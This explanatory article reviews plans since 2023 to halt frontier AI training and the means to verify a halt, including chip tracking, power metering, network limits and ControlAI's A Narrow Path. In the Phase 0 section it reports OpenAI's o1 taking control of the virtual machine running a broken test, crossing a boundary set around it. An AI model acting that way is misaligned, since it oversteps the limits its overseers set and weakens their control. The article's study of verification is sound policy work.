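# Plans to halt frontier AI training and build the means to verify the halt

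## What a halt on AI training needs to verify

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. A halt on frontier training is a binding stop, of any length, on training above an agreed scale. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and AI company employees have published plans to halt or slow this training. Many of them fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

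Under any of these plans, a country that stops while its rival carries on will lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models two countries, one six months behind the other. In its example, the follower keeps going and catches the halted leader after 12 months. So neither side has much reason to stop unless it can check that the other has stopped too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the available mechanisms for checking vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

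Anyone who drafts a plan has to decide whether to start a halt now with crude checks or let training continue while governments build good ones. Which option looks better depends on exactly what needs to be checked.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Training creates or changes a model by having computers work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Developers do both on AI chips, processors built for very fast arithmetic and housed by the thousands in buildings called data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the most detailed early survey of the subject, points out that a halt on training is hard to check because training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic at the level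 of the chip.

The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, a single operation on a computer. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission, recommend total training FLOP as a yardstick because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. One way to estimate it starts from the hardware:

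Training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × time in seconds

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), assuming 40% utilization. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an illustrative figure for training. Epoch AI, a research group that sizes data centers from satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2 as the largest in the world by computing capacity, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which is roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training.

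The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Colossus 2 data center could perform that many operations in under five hours. Any one training run would have less computing power available, since a data center can run many workloads at once, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes.

Rearranging the same formula gives the time a set of chips needs to reach a given total. The table assumes 40% utilization throughout.

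| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 20 days |

These times are the main part of what arms controllers call breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. A violator must also find chips, staff and data, which adds time, but it may save time by starting from a model it has already partly trained. Detection is useful only if it leaves the other side time to respond.

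Breakout time also shrinks during the halt if both sides keep installing chips. Gan's model assumes that total computing capacity doubles every six months, which is close to the seven-month doubling that Epoch AI reports for the largest single site since August 2024. In the model, the follower's breakout time falls from 12 months to 5.7 by the end of the second year, although neither country has trained anything new. If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months from the start. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real national capabilities, but it follows from the formula that more chips shorten breakout time.

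### Location, use and research

Inspectors can only monitor chips they know about. Tracking chips that have not yet left the factory looks manageable, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and Scher and Thiergart would track each chip from there to a registered data center. Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work would trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

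Searching for the buildings works only for large data centers. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The cooling for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10,000 threshold from a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may well do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state hiding its sites could have secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

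Even with a complete register of chips, governments would not know what the chips were doing. They could avoid this problem by switching all the chips off, but that would also stop the inference that businesses and public services rely on. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, suggests that a data center's operator might instead need to prove, for example, that its chips are running only inference, or that the model in use is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.

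Research also needs checking, because a limit in FLOP stands in for a level of capability, and the FLOP needed for that capability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take a ninth as much after two years, and by the table's figures 100,000 chips would reach it in about a month. Clusters that were harmless when the halt began would become dangerous without anyone adding a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, as this happens, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail.

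For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data center does. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills to do frontier work, and they rate interviews and whistleblower programs highly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours used by every workload, so that auditors can see what share goes into making models more capable. They argue that the basic version would not work against companies trying to cheat, but they think additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. The log would cover only the computers that a company discloses.

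### Which chips need watching

Scher and Thiergart first narrow down what has to be monitored. Most of the world's processors could not contribute to a large training run, and monitoring them would be expensive and intrusive for no gain. They start by excluding chips by type, using the definition of an advanced chip in US export controls, which leaves out most ordinary processors and most graphics chips made for home computers. They then consider excluding sites whose operators have too few AI chips to matter. Inspectors would visit to confirm what operators report.

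The operator has to show that the remaining chips are not being used for a large training run. In a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the two sides add up the unverified chip-hours. The site passes if there are too few of these for a forbidden run.

Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the computation they perform can exceed what an operator truthfully declares. For example, an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accept such gaps as normal, a cheating operator could hide extra computation in them.

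Excluding small sites is the weaker half of the scheme because distributed training can link chips in separate places into one run. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes. If the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could easily afford it. In the table, a cheater would move from the first row to the second, while each site would still look like the first row. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that a treaty could safely ignore even clusters of hundreds or a few thousand chips, and including them makes monitoring considerably more expensive and intrusive.

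### What each method can show

Human inspectors can count chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. If the host also lets the inspectors read the code, they can tell training from inference without new technology, but that code is among the most sensitive information a government may hold.

Power meters can measure how hard chips are working without access to the code. Scher and Thiergart had little confidence in them in 2024. If training ran at 40% utilization and inference at 20%, they reasoned, a cheat could disguise training by running it at half speed, and a state might accept the delay. Later work is more encouraging. Training proceeds in repeated rounds, which give its power draw a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips picked up this rhythm when training was hidden within a declared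 inference workload. The test caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Some governments would accept the extra computing, and the result covers only training in which the chips work in step.

Network taps record samples of the data passing between chips or servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines them with power sensors as separate layers, so that anyone cheating has to fool both.

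A treaty can also limit the network connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little data. Scher and Thiergart propose putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. These groups could serve customers but not join a large training run. They consider this one of the best options if governments need something soon. But it would hinder permitted work with images and video, and advances in distributed training could defeat it.

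A verifier can check whether declared work took place by re-running random segments from records the operator hands over and comparing the results. A match accounts for the chips' time and can confirm details such as the training data. But the re-run has to happen in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything, and nobody has built one.

On-chip mechanisms are hardware or firmware that reports or limits how a chip is used. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to signals from servers in known places, and a more advanced chip could be designed to run only with a current license. These mechanisms depend on a secret key inside the chip. If a government extracts the key, other hardware can impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart think that today's chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

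Companies' own reports support these methods but cannot replace them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this point about existing AI laws.

Few of these tools have been used outside the laboratory. Amodo describes its own pilot on a single rack of chips and another by the startup Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful because access can often substitute for technology. A government that lets inspectors into the building and shows them the code needs fewer sophisticated devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, though others need major investment first. The blogger David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent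 work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a halt today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centers to turn back on.

### Interim controls, build-out and resumption

The plans differ on three questions. The first is how to enforce the halt until good verification exists. These interim controls may be as blunt as cutting the power, and they have to work against a party that wants to cheat. The second is who builds the better verification system and when they start. The work includes testing the equipment, installing it in data centers and training the inspectors, all of which takes years for some methods, and a plan can schedule it before or during the halt. The third is what would allow training to resume. Verification can show that everyone has stopped, but not,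 by itself, that it is safe to resume. A plan might require working verification, proof that the next models are safe, or only that a set date has passed.

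## The first calls to pause training and track GPUs, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March 2023. Within about two weeks, a nonprofit called for a pause on training anything stronger, a well-known critic of AI development called for a much longer halt, and a Harvard researcher described how governments could check on large training runs. All three wanted someone to track GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips most developers use to train AI.

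### The six-month pause letter

The public debate began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023) reported the first wave of signatures on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the total later passed 31,000.

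During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts were to audit the protocols. Developers were also to help governments set up new regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power. The institute mentioned tracking only briefly, set no compute threshold and did not say who would verify the pause.

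Two days after the letter made the news, the institute added some detail in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, but didn't give a number. It also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a pause of the minimum length would have ended before the tracking existed. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. In Gan's later model, a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in less than six months.

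The institute was more specific in April, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It recommended that governments monitor computing at data centers and require a risk assessment before anyone could use large amounts of it. Chip firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, would alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs. In this brief the institute also described the pause as lasting until the labs had their safety protocols, which could take much longer than six months. It did not say who would decide whether the protocols were good enough.

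The labs did not pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Outsiders had no way to check this claim, a problem that a verifiable pause would have had to solve.

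In response, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies by September and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. He thought large GPU sites would be the easiest hardware to regulate, because few companies produce them and they can be seen from space. The institute was already asking governments to require registration of large amounts of computing power. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that governments still lacked the means to halt development: "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist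 right now".

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, according to Lawfare, introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more computing power than any previous model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. If anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, he expects that everyone on Earth will die, and he saw no plan that six extra months would rescue. (He and Nate Soares made the same case at length in a 2025 book.)

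He wanted the halt to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the ceiling as algorithms became more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and Thiergart cite, the ceiling would have to fall by about two-thirds each year.

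A shutdown is easier to check than a pause on selected training, but a ceiling on computing power still allows smaller runs. Yudkowsky did not explain how anyone would measure those runs or find GPUs sold before the tracking began. He relied on intelligence agencies and force. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the allies should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

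Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later, Yudkowsky added notes saying that he meant conventional attacks on data centers and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for acting against other countries. He did not expect governments to adopt the policy.

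The TIME article contains no test for when training could resume. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from its founding ideas to GPT-4, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. By his argument, the halt would have to last until someone solved that problem, perhaps 30 years or more, but he did not say who would judge whether it was solved.

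### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, gave the first detailed technical account of how to check compliance with rules on AI training. It aimed to let governments enforce whatever rules they agreed on for large training runs, such as a limit on total FLOP or a ban on certain training data, while permitted training continued. Shavit did not propose a halt. The scheme assumes that an operator will cheat only if it can still appear to comply.

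The scheme begins with the chips in a training run, each of which holds a portion of the model's weights (its internal numbers) in memory. At random moments, a chip's firmware would briefly freeze it and save a copy of its portion. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the copy was due could swap in false weights. The operator would keep the copy, and inspectors would get only a hash, a short code computed from the copy that in practice no other data will produce. The hash would prevent the operator from later presenting different weights, without requiring it to reveal its model.

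Inspectors then pick a random sample of the operator's chips. They confirm each serial number, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumed that a state with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat the firmware, but that doing so would probably leave physical damage an inspector would notice. A government that did not want inspectors in its data centers could send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

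A hash alone does not show whether a run was legal, so the operator must keep a training transcript for every run, containing the data in order, the settings and regular saved versions of the model. To confirm that a transcript shows how the saved weights were produced, the two sides re-run random parts of it on trusted computers. They can then check the transcript against the rules, for example by adding up the FLOP.

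The last part of the scheme is a directory of chip owners. An international group of governments would track chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart later proposed, and owners would report every resale or loss. The random inspections would also check the directory's accuracy, because an operator who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

### How many inspectors it would take

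Inspectors do not need to look at every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a whole run. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip carries such a snapshot. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n, so to catch the run with probability p, inspectors need:

Number of inspections = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

A training run of about 10^25 FLOP, spread over a year to use as few chips as possible, needs 314 H100s running at full speed. If the world has ten million such chips, about one in 32,000 takes part. Under Shavit's proposal, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is therefore about one in 33,500, and a 90% chance of catching the run takes about 77,000 inspections a year.

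| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed over a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | 10 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | 58 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Faster chips help cheats by reducing the number a run needs. Allowing for chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year for the run of about 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had in 2021. Epoch AI's current chip count would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, which is still a small staff for an international treaty.

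The estimate depends on the logging and the transcripts, and Shavit acknowledged gaps in both. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of proving how a model was trained, and Shavit left finding a secure one to future work. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many of them without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to find. The firmware also could not reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. This last gap is serious for a halt, because a government that wanted to keep training would do it on the exempt chips.

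Shavit gave no schedule for solving these problems but urged chipmakers to add the security features early, because inspectors would not be able to rely on any chip sold without them.

### One permitted project

By October 2023, one proposal combined a moratorium, a chip directory and a condition for training larger models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed banning advanced AI development everywhere except in a single, highly secure institution that member states would run together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Miotti later led the campaign group ControlAI.

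Outside the consortium, the ban would apply to training runs above a limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. This was stricter than the pause letter, and Google's 2022 model PaLM had already exceeded the limit with about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Enforcing it would mean policing fairly small runs, since 5,000 H100s at the 40% utilization assumed earlier would reach the limit in six days. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it as algorithms improved.

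Member governments would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block any run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new monitoring within a country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That seems optimistic, because several of the largest cloud companies train frontier models themselves, and a government that wants to cheat can tell its companies what to report. Hausenloy and colleagues made members responsible for verifying one another's enforcement and mentioned inspections like the IAEA's, but did not specify the rules. To sustain the ban in the long run, they proposed, citing Shavit, that members build a chip directory. Members would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

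The consortium would start its research from models at about the level of GPT-4. Its staff would try to build systems that are equally capable but provably safe, and would move on to slightly more capable ones only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer designs may be less capable and that competing companies would then prefer the unsafe ones, which is why they would give one institution a monopoly. They also accept that a single institution may do safety research more slowly than many independent groups.

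The ban on training large models outside the consortium has no end date. Other countries would share in the benefits of the consortium's work, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023), from the same month, proposed both the consortium and a global cap on computing power.

### Who counts, how fast, and who decides

Only Shavit explained how to count the chips, and the count depended on a group of governments that did not exist. The Future of Life Institute looked mainly to new regulators to do the checking, Yudkowsky did not say who would do it, and Hausenloy and colleagues relied on member states to check one another.

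None of these proposals included an estimate of how long it would take to set up tracking, and the number of chips to track has since grown. Shavit's figures imply that the world had fewer than two million AI chips in 2022, about a tenth of Epoch AI's current count. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al.) still described the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI as largely unregulated.

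The decision to resume training was no clearer. Hausenloy and colleagues set the most definite condition, proof of safety, but left the proof to the same institution that wanted to build the next model. They mentioned a monitoring agency that would ensure the institution used the best safety techniques. They did not say whether the agency could block the next model.

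## ControlAI's A Narrow Path, October 2024

A year after helping to propose the Multinational AGI Consortium, Andrea Miotti published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*, with colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024). The plan sets out a three-phase response to the risk of human extinction, meant to work for at least 20 years. In Phase 0 (Safety), each country passes laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Phase 1 (Stability), a treaty and new international bodies prevent rivalry between countries from undermining those laws. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

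*A Narrow Path* would let licensed companies go on training large models, so it is not quite a halt on frontier training. By contrast, Yudkowsky would have shut down every large GPU cluster, and the consortium proposal banned runs above 10^24 FLOP outside a single institution. *A Narrow Path* would outlaw superintelligence itself, along with a few kinds of AI that Miotti thinks would lead to it or make it impossible to prevent. He expected AI to transform work and education within five to ten years even with the ban in place, as he said that month in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

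That choice makes the plan cheaper for the economy than a halt, but harder to verify. Any very large training run would violate a halt, while under this plan inspectors would also need to know whether the run had a license and what the finished model could do.

### Phase 0: what each country would ban

National governments would carry out Phase 0. Besides superintelligence, they would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and what Miotti calls unbounded AIs, whose abilities the developer cannot predict.

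*A Narrow Path* would ban AIs from improving AIs, because a model that helps to build its successor could push AI past any limit a government had set. Almost all software helps to write other software, so Miotti and colleagues limited the ban to "found systems" that improve other found systems. This is their term for programs, such as ChatGPT, that are produced by mathematical optimization instead of by a person writing the code. A spreadsheet program is not a found system.

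In Miotti's examples, OpenAI could not have GPT-4 contribute considerably to the development of GPT-5. It could still have an AI transcribe its developers' meetings, and NVIDIA could still use AI to design chips. Miotti would leave it to company rules and the courts to settle cases in between, such as an OpenAI programmer getting a chatbot to write some code.

In the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader thought this ban did not belong in the plan because a version strict enough to work would be too unpopular to pass. A co-author replied that the definition covers only a small share of AI activity and does not affect most harmless software. But that share includes nearly all the AI systems people find useful today, as noted in another comment. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers. To enforce the ban, a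 regulator would have to inspect programmers' daily work, which satellites and power meters cannot detect.

Miotti's example of breakout was a test of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported the test in September 2024. The testers had set o1 a computer security exercise that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of the virtual machine that ran the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It did not leave the server, but it crossed one of the boundaries set around it. Miotti would require developers to show that their models cannot do this. A developer that discovered such an ability would have to remove or contain it, and if that failed, Miotti said, the model "shouldn't be around".

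The ban on unbounded AIs draws on practice in other kinds of engineering. A bridge designer can calculate beforehand how many cars the bridge will hold, and Miotti wants AI developers to say before release what a model can and cannot do. This is easy for an AI that only looks for cancer in scans, and feasible for AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For a general chatbot, the developer would have to rule out specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Miotti suggested that the developer might do this by proving that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not learned any indirectly.

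Nobody can yet give that kind of proof for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so this rule, taken strictly, would block the release of most frontier models, with or without a license. Miotti thought that bounding a general system was possible in principle but that nobody had done it.

### How a regulator would recognize too much intelligence

A ban on superintelligence needs some way to tell when a model is getting close. Miotti calls computing power the best available proxy, but still only a proxy. Developers know that a model trained with ten times the FLOP will be more capable, but they cannot predict which abilities it will gain. Better algorithms also raise capability without increasing training FLOP. So does giving a trained model more computing time to think about each answer, as OpenAI did with o1, and a limit on training does not cover this extra computation.

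The plan therefore also calls for testing AIs against remote workers, who do their jobs entirely through a computer. The regulator would give an AI and the workers the same tasks and compare the results. A model that did better than the workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computing went into it. Miotti preferred this to ordinary benchmarks, which developers learn to beat within a few years and which mostly compare AIs with one another.

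Miotti chose remote workers because AI research can be done at a computer. Once a model does such work as well as people, he expected it to speed up the development of its successors. The test did not exist in 2024. He wanted governments to start developing it through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, and expected the first versions to be imperfect. The test also comes late, since a regulator can run it only on a model that has already been trained.

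### Three licenses and two thresholds

In March 2025, ControlAI responded to the White House's request for comments on its coming AI policy. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) describes a regulator that issues three kinds of license.

| License | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | A plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting the model down |
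| Compute | Cloud companies and data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers' identities |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | A declared purpose; automatic approval if capability does not rise significantly |

ControlAI did not explain how it arrived at either number. The training threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act and is ten times the limit in the consortium proposal. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a run just under 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would produce a model that would have needed about ten times as much compute when the plan came out. ControlAI would let a board of experts change the thresholds.

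The licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second is roughly 100 H100s, while the threshold in MIRI's later draft is 16. By the formula from the first section, a data center just below 10^17 FLOP per second would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a single unlicensed site poses little danger. But a hundred of them working together would need about a month, and data centers of this size are far too small to identify from satellite images.

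ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for use in any country, would give the regulator powers to withdraw licenses, delete AI systems and prosecute developers. The full plan adds the power to break up a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would also need a way to shut a model down. One forum reader worried that they would hesitate to use it because a shutdown costs them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns, but then concluded that this was probably the plan's intention anyway, once chips had built-in controls.

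### Phase 1: the treaty and its institutions

National laws will not last if the countries that pass them see others racing ahead. Phase 1 is meant to prevent this with a treaty and an inspectorate, the International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the IAEA. The commission would track the world's stock of AI computing power, check that each member has a licensing system and enforces the bans, and let members monitor one another. In effect, it would inspect the national regulators as well as the data centers. It would presumably start with the hardware records that data centers keep for their compute licenses.

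The treaty would also create a shared laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), making the consortium idea one part of a larger system. Under military-grade security, GUARD's staff could do more advanced work than companies could legally do. Members would receive the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe, which would give countries a reason to join beyond the fear of extinction.

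The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive those benefits, since a discovery that cures diseases may also help someone create one. Miotti agreed that the problem would remain even with AI that people fully control, because a more powerful AlphaFold could help design new pathogens. He said GUARD might release some results only to member governments, so a country deciding whether to sign could not be sure how much it would get.

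The plan would put an Executive Board like the UN Security Council at the top, with vetoes for its permanent members. The futurist David Wood chaired a discussion of the plan in November 2024 and collected the audience's questions in *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024). One questioner objected that the great powers could veto enforcement against themselves, and recalled that a dispute over vetoes had helped defeat the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, a panelist, answered that countries would agree much faster if they could keep their vetoes. He suggested an initial treaty that is good enough for Phase 0, followed by a stronger one without vetoes. Until the second treaty took effect, a permanent member that broke the rules could veto the response.

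Whitfield also saw nothing in the plan to prevent Phase 1 from starting before Phase 0 was complete. This matters because a country that bans superintelligence on its own has no way to know whether its rivals have done the same.

### Inspectors first, better chips later

Miotti argued that the institutions and the political agreement should come first, and that governments should not wait for technology. He said verification could start with inspectors who turn up "with a suit and with a bag". In 2024, large data centers already used a great deal of electricity and were hard to hide, and only a few companies could make the chips.

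Miotti hoped that monitoring would next be built into the chips. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and others were working on chips that could show whether a training run had a valid license and how much computing it used. Miotti called this the gold standard and thought it would give inspectors a clearer view than they have of nuclear programs. He did not say when such chips would be ready or what would happen to the millions of older ones. Scher and Thiergart doubted that today's chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

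In the meantime, the plan would cap the total computing power of any one data center. Miotti argued that this would lengthen breakout time, the time a violator needs to complete a banned training run. If the law limited only the size of training runs, the owner of a huge data center could break it in days. With a cap on data centers, the owner would have to smuggle in more chips first or accept a run that takes years, giving other countries time to notice and react. He stressed that governments could impose the cap immediately.

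Miotti called the cap "pretty high" but did not give a figure in the interview. The table shows how many H100-equivalents per site different caps would allow, assuming 40% utilization.

| Breakout time wanted | Cap if the forbidden run is 10^25 FLOP | Cap if the forbidden run is 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 1 year | 790 | 79,000 |
| 3 years | 260 | 26,000 |

Colossus 2 is almost 19 times as large as the biggest data center that would need at least a year to perform 10^27 FLOP. A cap low enough to cause a meaningful delay would now require removing chips from data centers that are already running, which was much less of a problem when Miotti proposed the cap.

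With efficiency tripling each year, a site built to the three-year cap would, a year later, need only one year to reach the same capability. The cap on each site also does not limit how many sites a country has. Docker asked about a training run spread over a hundred data centers. Miotti answered that slow connections make such runs inefficient, and that a strong monitoring system could catch them even without special chips. Scher and Thiergart were less confident, because a government set on cheating could accept the inefficiency. To remain effective, the cap needs a limit on a country's total computing power or some check on data passing between sites.

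### Phase 2 and the end of the 20 years

Phase 2 is mostly a research program. Miotti compares AI research today to the study of heat before thermometers, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and wrote down the difference. Researchers have no unit of intelligence and no theory that predicts what a given amount of data and computing will produce. If they had both, he thinks, engineers could find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people and stay below it by a safety margin, as they do with the load on a bridge. They could then build what he calls transformative AI, which would be powerful enough to speed up science and the economy but would still be a tool.

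Phase 2 does not end with permission to build superintelligence. The plan's summary contains no test for lifting the ban and names no one who would decide. Licensed companies never stop training, and GUARD works under looser limits from the start, so unlike other plans, this one raises the question of resumption only for superintelligence.

The 20 years are a standard for the measures to meet rather than a date when the halt ends. Miotti called the number a "forcing function" because naming a figure makes policy writers ask whether their measures, with all of them in place, would really prevent superintelligence for that long. He also thought 20 years a sensible allowance for slow governments. He said they could set up the institutions and lay the scientific foundations sooner if they hurried, but he did not want to count on that. Miotti agreed with Docker that superintelligence should wait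 for as long as it takes to understand and control it, and that 20 years gives people something to rally around.

The measures would probably fail his own test. He and his colleagues guessed in 2024 that superintelligence was three to 15 years away, so the laws would have to hold for some time after it became possible. They would rely mainly on controlling large data centers, but the plan lets people keep improving algorithms by hand. Even if algorithmic progress slowed sharply, to a doubling of efficiency every two years, a capability that now takes 100,000 H100s would take about 100 after 20 years, which is roughly the threshold for a compute license. A forum reader called this the plan's main weakness.

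In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) warned that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible "within a few years", and concluded that governments must act quickly. But signing a treaty quickly would not stop algorithms from improving afterward. To last 20 years, the ban would also need limits on research, or the measurements promised for Phase 2 would have to arrive early.

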